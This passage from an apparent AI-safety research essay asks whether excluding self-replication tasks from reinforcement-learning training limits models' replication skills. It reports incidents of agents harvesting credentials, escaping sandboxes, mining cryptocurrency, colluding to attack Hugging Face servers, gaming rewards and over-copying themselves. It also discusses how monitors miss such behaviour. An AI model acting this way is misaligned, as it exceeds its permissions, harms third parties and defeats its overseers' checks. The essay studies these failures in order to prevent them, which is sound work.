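The list should also include imitation examples. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models that learn to cheat for reward, researchers removed every cheating example from the data a small Qwen model would imitate. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement-learning run.

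### Screening the tasks

Next, a classifier checks each task against the rule. This would usually be a language model that reads the instruction and the grader. Suppose a collection has 100,000 tasks and the rule covers 1 percent of them. The classifier catches 95 percent of the covered tasks and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

- covered tasks found: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- covered tasks missed: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50
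- harmless tasks flagged: 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950

Only 16 percent of the 5,900 flagged tasks are really covered. If the developer discards them all, it loses about five harmless tasks for each covered one. The result depends heavily on how much the rule covers, even when the classifier stays the same:

| Share of tasks covered | Found | Missed | Harmless tasks flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
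| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 83% |

At these error rates, even a narrow rule that covers 0.1 percent of tasks discards 4,995 harmless tasks to remove the 95 it covers, unless someone reviews the flagged tasks first.

Checking 5,900 flags at five minutes each would take one person about 12 weeks, which a large developer can afford. A second classifier would be faster. If it had the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would confirm the flags on about 903 covered tasks and only 248 harmless ones. But the covered tasks left in the collection would rise from 50 to about 98. The two classifiers' mistakes would probably overlap, though, because both would have trouble with the same ambiguous tasks.

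Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions reviewers who dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Those flags concerned problems such as opportunities to cheat, but a reviewer who sees five false alarms for every correct flag could easily make the same mistake with replication tasks.

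The 50 missed tasks would probably be the ones whose text gives no hint of a listed activity, like the request to get a support assistant running on a new machine. Testing the grader would find some of them. Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, proposes a test for a different fault, in which the program that computes the reward can see the model's private reasoning. The developer changes only the reasoning in a recorded rollout and checks whether the reward changes. The same method should show whether a grader rewards persistence, because the developer can add a restart setting to otherwise identical work and check whether the score rises.

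### Screening the rollouts

Some listed actions appear only when the agent attempts the task. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 percent of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused it because the environment was simulated. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution, and included the model guessing large numbers of passwords. At that rate, a run of a million episodes would contain about 250 such cases, and the task descriptions would reveal few of them.

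Developers already do some of this screening for other reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes automatic screening of 15 percent of the model's reinforcement-learning transcripts. For a closer review, a tool summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, and Claude models read about 400 of them in full. The review found some instances of the model working around a restriction to reach credentials, tools or information it was not meant to have, which is very close to an item on the exclusion list.

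Reading a random sample of rollouts usually finds common problems but often misses rare ones. If a fraction f of rollouts contain a listed action, the chance that a sample of n rollouts includes at least one such rollout is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

The fault that Redwood Research discusses affected about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and it had gone unnoticed in two earlier models as well. A sample of 100 episodes would have had a 99.98 percent chance of including an affected one. If an action occurs in 0.01 percent of rollouts, a sample of 100 has a 1 percent chance of including it, and a sample of 400 has a 4 percent chance. The developer would have to read about 30,000 rollouts to reach 95 percent, so it has to screen all rollouts automatically to find rare actions.

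Anthropic carried out a review of this kind in the summer of 2026. It first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where Claude had reached the real internet, and disclosed three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident there, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement-learning environments. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

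A developer can therefore screen hundreds of times more transcripts than a large training run produces. But internet access is easy to search for because web addresses are recognisable. A colleague's key looks like any other key, so a first stage for credential harvesting would have to flag far more transcripts or miss far more incidents. Finding four known incidents again is also weak evidence of how much the review would catch, because a screen that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

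The original search failed because some transcripts weren't in the set being searched, which no classifier can correct. The model's own explanations can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. In another incident the reasoning helped, because the monitor reacted only after the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A developer should therefore probably screen each rollout both with and without the reasoning, and accept the extra false alarms.

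### Dropping, zero reward and penalties

The developer can drop a flagged rollout from the update, give it zero reward, or penalise it. The differences come from the policy gradient, the rule that turns rewards into changes to the weights. For a group of n attempts at the same task,

update ∝ A_1 ∇log π(rollout 1) + … + A_n ∇log π(rollout n)

Here π(rollout i) is the probability that the model produces rollout i, and ∇log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. A_i is the rollout's advantage, its reward minus the group's average.

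Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at moving a company's assistant to a new server, and 8 pass. In 2 of the passing attempts, the model used a colleague's key, and the screen flags those attempts. Normally, a pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0.

| Treatment of the 2 flagged rollouts | Group average | Advantage of the 6 clean passes | Advantage of the 8 failures | Advantage of the 2 flagged |
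|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Dropped before averaging | 0.43 | +0.57 | −0.43 | left out |
| Dropped after averaging | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | left out |
| Zero reward | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Penalty (reward of −1) | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

Zero reward is a mild penalty, because the two flagged rollouts get the same advantage as a failed attempt. It is neutral only if the group's average is also zero, which here means that no other attempt passed. Methods such as *DSPO* (2025) discard such a group. A developer could therefore give zero to every attempt at a covered task and get the same result as removing the task, although this would waste computing power. This works only if the algorithm compares rewards within a task. If it compares them with an average over many tasks, giving zero to every attempt would discourage everything the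 model did on the covered task, including the harmless steps.

A rollout can be dropped before or after the group's rewards are averaged, and the choice affects the other rollouts in the group. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two options for answers that a length limit had cut off. In the example above, dropping after averaging leaves advantages that sum to −1 (6 × 0.50 − 8 × 0.50), so on balance the update makes the remaining rollouts less likely. Because probabilities must add up to one, some of the probability they lose can go to rollouts of the flagged kind. Dropping before averaging avoids this because the remaining advantages sum to zero.

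Cut-off answers are the best-studied case of dropping. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that at first penalised these answers, which sometimes penalised sound reasoning for its length. Leaving them out of the update made training more stable and improved the results. But training then no longer directly discourages the dropped behaviour. In *VL Norm* (2025), dropping overlong answers produced the longest answers of any method in the comparison. In *EasyPPO* (2026), researchers left cut-off answers out of all updates, and eventually nearly every answer was too long.

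*EasyPPO* also gives the reason. Dropping changes the quantity that training maximises from the average reward to the average reward among the rollouts that remain:

E[R] becomes E[R | not dropped]

A model that harvested keys in 90 percent of its rollouts and passed every time in the other 10 percent would have a perfect score on the second measure. The comparison with long answers is imperfect, since longer reasoning often helps a model get the answer right, so training favors it for that reason too. But using a colleague's key also helps a model pass. If the screen flags many of a task's rollouts, removing the whole task is safer than dropping the flagged rollouts one at a time.

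Some systems now interrupt a rollout before it ends. Anthropic has a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, and it uses a modified version in its higher-risk training environments. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and trigger an automatic pause if nobody resolves the alert in that time. The developer still has to decide how to score an interrupted rollout. If the grader gives the unfinished work zero, the developer has penalised the rollout, perhaps without meaning to.

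### Repeating the screening

Environments change during a run, and even an unchanged environment produces different rollouts as the model learns. A model that fails a migration task in the first week may pass it in the third by using a key it shouldn't have. A developer therefore has to screen rollouts throughout training.

Anthropic had an automated review of all environments before and during training, but by the spring of 2026 the company was producing new environments faster than the review could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system around an agreed specification and required every repaired environment to get a new certificate before it returned to training. They flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for cheating opportunities, broken tasks or misconfiguration. They were not looking for replication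 tasks, but a developer that certifies its environments this way could add a replication check with fairly little extra work.

If a covered task gets into training anyway, the developer can go back to a copy of the model saved before it trained on that task. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training this way because the model had begun gaming its rewards. Going back after a month of training would be much more expensive.

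### Skill and inclination

Dropping a rollout in which the agent successfully copies model weights limits how skilled it becomes at copying them. The update can then make copying more reliable only through skills that carry over from other tasks.

A penalty mainly changes what a model is inclined to do, so the model can still know every step. In *Countdown-Code*, raising the penalty for cheating reduced the cheating rate from 38 to 15 percent on one set of coding problems outside the training tasks and from 14 to 3 percent on another. These rates don't show whether the model forgot how to cheat or learned not to. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that stronger penalties suppress bad behaviour better but also more often teach a model to evade the monitor.

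*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) proposes a fourth treatment. The reward stays unchanged, but flagged rollouts update only a separate set of weights, which the developer can later remove. Like dropping, this treatment is aimed at skill, and it depends on the skill ending up in those weights.

A model's inclination to replicate needs separate treatment from its ability, because some forms of replication require very little skill. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 21 models run a service on a computer cluster, counting three models twice because they ran with and without extended reasoning. No instruction mentioned replication. In the first setting, the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore normal response times. In at least one of ten trials, 14 of the 21 made more copies of themselves than the job needed.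 In the second setting, an automated process was shutting copies down and the agent had to keep the service available. There, 11 of the 21 made too many copies.

The same model could behave very differently in the two settings. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies in the first but did so in 90 percent of trials in the second, while Qwen-2.5-72B did so in every trial in the first and none in the second. Instructing the agent not to use any of the cluster's resources in the overload task helped with some models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and OpenAI's o4-mini dropped from replicating in 90 percent of trials to 20 percent. Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning, dropped only from 100 percent to 90.

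These results should be discounted somewhat. Adding copies is the normal response to an overloaded service, so the first setting mostly measures how far a model overdoes a legitimate job. In the second setting, the researchers counted a separate new deployment as the correct solution. The closed models copied only the agent program, which kept querying the model over the internet, so this wasn't self-replication in the strict sense. Each setting also had only ten trials, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

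Making a copy often took a single standard command that any model trained on cloud operations will know, so excluding replication-relevant tasks from training would hardly have changed the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same skills in both settings.

A developer can shape a model's inclination to replicate without giving it practice at replicating. Anthropic takes ordinary tasks, makes them impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only for accepting that it can't finish. A replication version might put a colleague's key to a locked server within reach and reward the agent for leaving the key alone. In an experiment that branched off midway through Mythos 5's training, adding more environments of this general kind reduced biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. The average score was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared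 with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic had left its early versions of these environments out of the final model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazier, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

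## Replication skills that training rewards by accident

A training collection can reward a listed activity even if none of its tasks calls for it. On 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on files stored online, but the agent had no internet access. It kept trying, and eventually made a failed attempt to get online through an internal service that supplies agents with software. Five days later, an agent in another run needed a missing protein file. It looked for the file using a publicly exposed access token for an account on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had given the agent that token, so this was credential harvesting. OpenAI describes both episodes in its technical report on a much larger incident in July.

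### How an obstacle becomes a lesson

Accidental reward is reward that an agent earns, through a flaw in the environment, for behaviour the designers did not intend. For example, an agent meets an obstacle, such as a missing file or a blocked network, and gets past it by obtaining more access or computing power. Because the grader checks only the result, a passing rollout also reinforces the step that obtained the extra access or computing power.

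The strength of the lesson depends on how much the extra access helps. Suppose a fraction f of the attempts in a group use it and pass with probability p₁, while the others pass with probability p₀. The group's expected average reward is f·p₁ + (1 − f)·p₀, so the attempts that use the extra access have an average advantage of

p₁ − [f·p₁ + (1 − f)·p₀] = (1 − f)(p₁ − p₀)

If one attempt in 16 uses it, the formula gives these values:

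| Effect of the extra access or compute | Pass rate with it | Pass rate without it | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an otherwise impossible task | 100% | 0% | +0.94 |
| Helps a lot with a hard task | 100% | 25% | +0.70 |
| Helps a little with an easy task | 100% | 90% | +0.09 |
| Makes no difference | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Broken tasks are therefore the worst case. The model learns nothing from a broken task until an attempt gets around the obstacle. That attempt receives nearly the largest possible advantage, and it is the only success the model can learn from.

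Broken tasks are also hard to avoid. OpenAI tries to fix them, but says unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure that every problem in a large run can be solved as intended. Anthropic has found that environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

### Mining cryptocurrency during training

The best-known case fits this explanation badly. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding agent built by a research team affiliated with Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms because the team's training servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alarms recurred over several runs, at times when the agent was running code. The team found from the logs that the agent had started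 the activity. It had diverted processors from training to mining and, in one instance, opened a remote connection to an outside machine. The researchers then tightened the model's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

Using the training processors for mining is very close to unsanctioned compute acquisition. However, the agent wasn't asked to mine and didn't need to in order to complete the tasks, and the team's account doesn't show that any grader rewarded it. If mining made no difference to whether an attempt passed, its average advantage was zero, and if it slowed the agent down, the advantage was negative. Mining could still have occurred by chance in a few passing rollouts, where training would have reinforced it. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning, which describes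 the circumstances more than the cause.

Agents can also do harmful things in training that the reward doesn't encourage. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave eight small models ordinary coding problems along with some background, for example that a file recorded the model's results and that the model might be abandoned if they were poor. Only the coding tests determined the reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did something harmful in 74.4 percent of training runs, and the other seven models did so in 3.3 to 29.2 percent. These figures count any run with at least one harmful act, and the researchers wrote the background to provide a motive. Still, something similar could have happened with ROME.

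Whatever the cause, searching the task list would not have helped, because ROME trained on tasks such as repairing code, debugging and system administration. A developer looking for tasks about acquiring compute would have had no reason to remove them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July incident happened during an evaluation in which OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to exploit a software vulnerability. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used credentials found online, ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. METR concludes that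 they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

Impossible tasks were again a large part of the problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

An evaluation doesn't update the model's weights, so the attack didn't reinforce any behavior. People soon suspected that earlier training had made the model inclined to attack. In August, the software developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on cybersecurity tasks, which reward a model for any steps that reach the goal. METR could not determine whether earlier training was responsible, because the earlier training incidents were outside the scope of its investigation.

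OpenAI's report, published later that month, largely confirms that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour, but its examples are more mundane than cybersecurity exercises. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social-media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent found it could gain administrator rights and used them to change the time. Cases like these earned positive reward, and out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack.

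The message board also had a precedent. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this training led other agents to improvise their own channels. The more serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one run.

The evidence for a causal link is weaker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in July. Accidental reward would produce a rising rate of probing, but a model might also probe more as it becomes more capable. The agents in July also had other reasons to go out of bounds, including impossible tasks, very long reasoning and encouragement from one another.

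Similar behaviour can also come from instructions. The Claude models that got into three organisations' systems during misconfigured security exercises had been told to attack. One of them, Mythos 5, tried and failed to raise money for a phone number it needed to register an account. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, the company suspected that flawed training environments had also played some part.

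### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Accidental reward might also explain some of the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Anthropic says engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way into a system and had a working one the next morning. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the outside reviewers found a real jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses, about seven months ahead of the trend, and a less clear gain in finding them. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these capabilities. If so, training produced a skill that is very useful for replication, though no one had deliberately included it in the tasks.

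Mythos Preview had some unplanned practice at these skills during training. Anthropic's system card reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent, after which it downloaded data that let it take a shortcut through the task. In about 0.2 percent of episodes, an automated review flagged the model for gaining more access inside its environment than intended or for recovering deliberately hidden information.

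These rates sound tiny, but the run was large. Anthropic has not published the number of episodes. One outside estimate, extrapolated from public data, is about 10⁸, which would give:

- successful network circumventions: 0.0001 × 10⁸ = 10,000
- flagged escalations of access: 0.002 × 10⁸ = 200,000

The estimate is plausible, since Reflection AI reported more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. It could also be far too high. A run of one million episodes, about the size of NVIDIA's main stage, would give only 100 circumventions and 2,000 escalations. The rates come from a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts, so the lower one may be based on a few dozen cases. The counts may also include episodes that earned no reward, because the system card doesn't report how many of the rollouts passed.

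Ten thousand successes would still be a substantial amount of practice. A collection of 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts each produces only 16,000 rollouts, including the failures. But what the model learned would depend on how varied the successes were. Its workaround for the network restrictions matched one it later used in an audit, so thousands of episodes may have taught it the same trick. It escalated its access in more varied ways, but a training sandbox offers few kinds of target, whereas Mythos Preview could exploit subtle flaws in web browsers and operating systems. Accidental practice therefore seems unlikely to be the main source of its skill.

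Another explanation is that Anthropic trained the model on cyberattacks deliberately. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning well, because there is a vast amount of open-source software to practise on and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Mythos Preview also improved more in cybersecurity than in most other areas, which often results from targeted practice. Deliberate training would explain the breadth of the skill better than sandbox tricks do. But this explanation is an inference from test scores, and it contradicts Anthropic's statement unless "explicitly" is read narrowly. For instance, a coding collection could include many tasks about security flaws without anyone intending to train an attacker.

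Skill at exploiting programs may simply come from general programming skill, since it requires reading code closely, understanding how it can fail and trying things until one works, all of which a good programmer does anyway. Opus 5 provides a partial test. Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of its training, and it still came close to Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses, though it remained well behind at exploiting them. General programming skill therefore seems to explain much of the ability to find weaknesses, but perhaps not all of the ability to exploit them. Epoch AI also saw the clearer jump in exploitation.

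Accidental reward could have contributed to that remaining part, and so could deliberate practice. The direct test would be to retrain the same model with the faulty environments repaired and compare the two versions, but that would be very expensive. It would be cheaper, though less direct, to look at how the rates changed during training. OpenAI published a curve for out-of-bounds probing, which rose, while Anthropic gave one figure for the whole sample. Anthropic's low figure is a little puzzling if training rewarded the behaviour, because internet access would help with many tasks. Anthropic may have repaired the environments as it found the faults, or the model may have found few opportunities that worked.

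### Willing or able

A model that has earned reward by circumventing restrictions may have become better at it, or merely more inclined to try. Anthropic's two network figures separate these factors:

P(circumvents) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

0.01% = 0.05% × 20%

The first factor is mostly willingness and the second mostly skill. Rewarding successful attempts should raise both, because training favours rollouts with a successful attempt over those with a failed attempt or none. A single pair of averages can't show which factor rose more.

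The experimental evidence is mainly about willingness. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained an Opus-class Anthropic model on 80 real environments known to allow cheating. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, the trained model left its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. But another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment could not measure whether the attacks would have worked.

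OpenAI's follow-up tests support this. The tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when the company used ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). New instructions don't remove a skill, so much of the behaviour in July must have depended on inclination.

This willingness to take forbidden shortcuts to a good score also has limits, and it differs from wanting to spread to other machines. Qi and colleagues' model behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation. An early version of Mythos Preview refused to help steal model weights, even under pressure, although its training had included the network circumventions.

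The objection that accidental reward raises willingness more than skill therefore seems right on the evidence so far. But greater willingness can also lead to greater skill, because a model that tries more often gets more practice. If attempts become ten times as common, the model has ten times as many to learn from in training.

### Shortcuts that outlast the flaw

How far such lessons spread is less certain. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested this with four small environments, each with a deliberate loophole. A model could earn more reward by behaving safely only when it seemed to be under test, by copying text to satisfy an automatic measure, by altering a score field it could access, or by overstating its confidence in its answers. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without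 being instructed to.

The shortcuts carried over to other settings only in limited ways. This is more reassuring than the result from Qi and colleagues, who used many more environments and a much larger model. None of the four loopholes involved credentials, compute or copying, so the study provides little direct evidence about replication.

The paper also found that models' ordinary task scores sometimes stayed the same or improved while they were learning to cheat, so a developer that watches only those scores could miss the cheating. The shortcuts also passed from a stronger model to weaker ones that learned by imitating it. ROME's developers trained it this way, on about 300 billion tokens of recorded attempts by stronger models, including Claude. Even if a developer removed all its own faulty environments, its model could still pick up shortcuts from models trained in someone else's.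 In several cases, shortcuts were harder to remove when a model had learned them by reinforcement than by imitation, which is a reason to avoid rewarding them in the first place.

### What an edited task list leaves in

Filtering out tasks about the four listed activities would not have removed the tasks involving the spreadsheet, the protein file, the software library or the social-media post. Filtering the task list alone therefore can't prevent accidental practice, even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

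Training is more likely to reward some replication skills by accident than others. Agents often fail ordinary tasks because they lack a file, a permission or a connection, so training could easily reward credential harvesting. It could also reward acquiring extra compute, which can help when a job is slow. Copying its own weights or surviving a reboot would hardly ever help an agent finish a spreadsheet. Removing replication-relevant tasks should therefore limit practice at copying weights more reliably than practice at harvesting credentials. This may matter little for the latest Claude and GPT models, which almost always broke in during the Palisade experiment, but more for smaller open-weight models, which often didn't.

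To close the gap, a developer has to reduce p₁ − p₀, the amount by which the forbidden step raises the chance of reward. Making the task solvable by legitimate means raises p₀. If 90 percent of legitimate attempts pass, the advantage of an illicit one falls from +0.94 to at most +0.09. The developer can also lower p₁ by blocking the extra access, or by screening rollouts and giving zero reward to those that used it.

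Screening alone is the weakest of these repairs when a task is impossible. If the screen catches 90 percent of illicit successes, p₁ falls to 0.1 and the average advantage is again +0.09. The average advantage stays above zero unless the screen is perfect or the developer adds a penalty, because every honest attempt still fails. The only successes that earn the reward are those the screen missed, so the model practices circumventing restrictions in ways the developer can't see.

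## What carries over from coding and operations training

Even if a developer removed every replication task from its collection and repaired every environment that accidentally rewarded replication skills, the model would still spend most of its training on coding and operations work, which uses many of the same skills. Training on one kind of task can improve a model at another, an effect called transfer. If transfer from coding and operations work to replication is strong, exclusion achieves little.

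Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that even training a model to be a helpful assistant might transfer to replication. GPT-4 may be an example, because the released version completed three more of the twelve tasks than a pre-release version OpenAI had given them. The released version had extra fine-tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness, which was not aimed at replication.

The evidence is weak, since each agent tried each task only once. Greater willingness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the overseers replaced refusals in all the runs. A model that follows instructions better might make a better agent, whatever the instructions are.

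### A simple model of transfer

Let J_r be a model's expected reward on a replication task r. The gradient of J_r, written g_r, is the direction of weight change that raises J_r fastest. A training step on another task i moves the weights by η·g_i, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. To a first approximation,

change in J_r ≈ η (g_i · g_r) = η × |g_i| × |g_r| × similarity

The dot stands for the inner product of the two gradients, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. At a similarity of 1, practising task i is as good as practising the replication task itself. At 0 it makes no difference, and below 0 it makes the model worse at replicating. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation to decide which kind of task a model should train on next.

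The total gain on the replication task is the sum of these contributions over the whole collection. Excluding the replication tasks removes only their contributions.

Take an invented collection of 1,000 tasks whose gradients all have the same length. Twenty are replication tasks with a similarity of 1, and the other 980 have some lower similarity s. The replication tasks contribute 20 units and the others 980 × s, so exclusion removes this share of the gain:

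20 / (20 + 980 × s)

| Similarity of the other 980 tasks | Their contribution | Share of the gain that exclusion removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98 | 17% |
| 0.02 | 19.6 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 67% |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 95% |

Excluding replication tasks removes half the gain when the similarity s equals the ratio of replication tasks to other tasks, which is about 0.02 here. If replication tasks were only 0.1 percent of the collection, s would have to be about 0.001. A narrow rule therefore removes much of the gain only if each ordinary task contributes very little to it.

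In the same calculation, a broader rule could remove much more of the gain. Suppose 100 of the other tasks are ordinary twins, such as moving a company's model to a new server, with a similarity of 0.5, and the remaining 880 have a similarity of 0.05. The replication tasks then contribute 20 units, the twins 50 and the rest 44. Excluding only the replication tasks removes 18 percent of the gain, while excluding the twins as well removes 61 percent.

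### Why the similarity is hard to measure

Developers can compute the similarity of gradients and use it in the formula to estimate what carries over. Taken at face value, some measurements would be very encouraging for exclusion. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) studied small language models that learned an added task during pretraining. In a model with 20 million weights, the gradient from unrelated text had a similarity of about 0.10 to the added task's gradient. In a model with a billion weights, the average similarity was below 0.0001.

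Training on one subject can improve performance on another even when the two produce dissimilar weight changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. The weight changes from different subjects had a similarity of around 0.00001. Reinforcement learning on one subject raised scores by an average of 6.8 points on that subject and 2.3 points on the others.

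In the invented example, exclusion would remove more than 99.9 percent of the gain if the similarity is 0.00001, but only about 6 percent if it is 0.34, the ratio of the score gains. The comparison is loose, because the researchers compared total weight changes instead of gradients at a single step, and several of the individual score changes are within the margin of error. The ratio of score gains is still the better guide, because scores are what matter for replication.

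The approximation can also miss harm. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 57.7 at the end. Yet when they trained on all four together, the gradients for mathematics and question answering had a similarity close to zero throughout. They write the full effect of a weight change δ on an earlier task's loss (a measure of error) as

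change in loss = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is now the gradient of that loss. The second term, which the simple model drops, depends on curvature: H describes how the gradient itself changes along the way. A small weight change in a sensitive direction can therefore do a lot of damage even when the first term is near zero. Ding and colleagues also found that some parts of the network conflicted and others reinforced each other, which an average over the whole model hides.

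Yang and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. The gradients for mathematics and coding aligned weakly, and often negatively, with those for other subjects, so their method trained on these two subjects less than uniform sampling would have. Scores in mathematics and coding still improved.

The formula also assumes that contributions add up. If a model has already learned most of a skill from ordinary tasks, replication tasks add little, and excluding them removes less than the formula predicts. But ordinary training may also raise a model's success rate on a replication task to the few percent at which practice starts to work, and exclusion would then remove more than predicted.

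### The closest test so far

A more direct way to measure transfer is to leave one kind of task out of training and then test the model on it. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, did this with an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They sorted about 3,500 command-line environments into eight domains, set some tasks aside for testing, and ran reinforcement learning on different selections of domains. The narrowest selection had only debugging and systems tasks, with about 800 environments. Before any of these runs, the model had learned by imitating about 78,000 recorded attempts.

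| Domain of the test tasks | After imitation only | After training on all eight domains | After training on debugging and systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 43.5% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Systems | 26.2% | 52.4% | 46.4% |
| Security | 21.9% | 40.6% | 46.9% |
| Build | 34.4% | 42.6% | 45.9% |
| Data | 29.2% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Graph | 28.1% | 68.8% | 53.1% |
| Numerical | 45.5% | 69.7% | 57.6% |
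| Text | 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The security result is the most relevant to replication. The model improved at least as much on security tasks when they were excluded from its training as when they were included. The percentages correspond to 7, 13 and 15 solved tasks out of 32, so the difference between the last two is too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign that excluding security tasks held the model back.

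Pooling the six domains that the narrow run left out gives a more reliable estimate. The percentages imply that the model solved 75 of the 232 tasks in those domains after imitation, 126 after training on all domains, and 115 after training only on debugging and systems. Excluding the six domains therefore reduced the gain from 51 tasks to 40, or by about 22 percent. Some of that reduction probably had another cause, because the narrow run also did slightly worse on the two domains it did practise, perhaps because it had fewer and less varied tasks.

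Leaving out three-quarters of the environments, including every one in the tested domains, removed only about a fifth of the improvement in those domains. This is evidence against relying on exclusion, since a rule against replication tasks would leave out far fewer environments.

But the result may overstate transfer to replication. All the test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, and the agent used the same harness throughout, so it may have partly learned to use that harness and handle that style of task. None of the domains was self-replication, and a model of this size has more basic mistakes left to correct than a leading model.

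### Where transfer is weak

Earlier work on reasoning found that transfer is uneven. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved at other subjects, while models trained by imitation generally did not. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the effects varied across the six subjects it covered. Selecting training problems by difficulty helped within a subject but reduced transfer to others. Yang and colleagues found that training on problems about tables raised scores on simulation problems by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 points for the same amount of mathematics.

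Agents show larger gaps between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models in one of five text environments at a time: online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, a crafting game, household chores and a simple grid world. The larger model's score rose by an average of about 41 points in the environment it had trained in, but by only 3.4 points in the other four. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.3 points.

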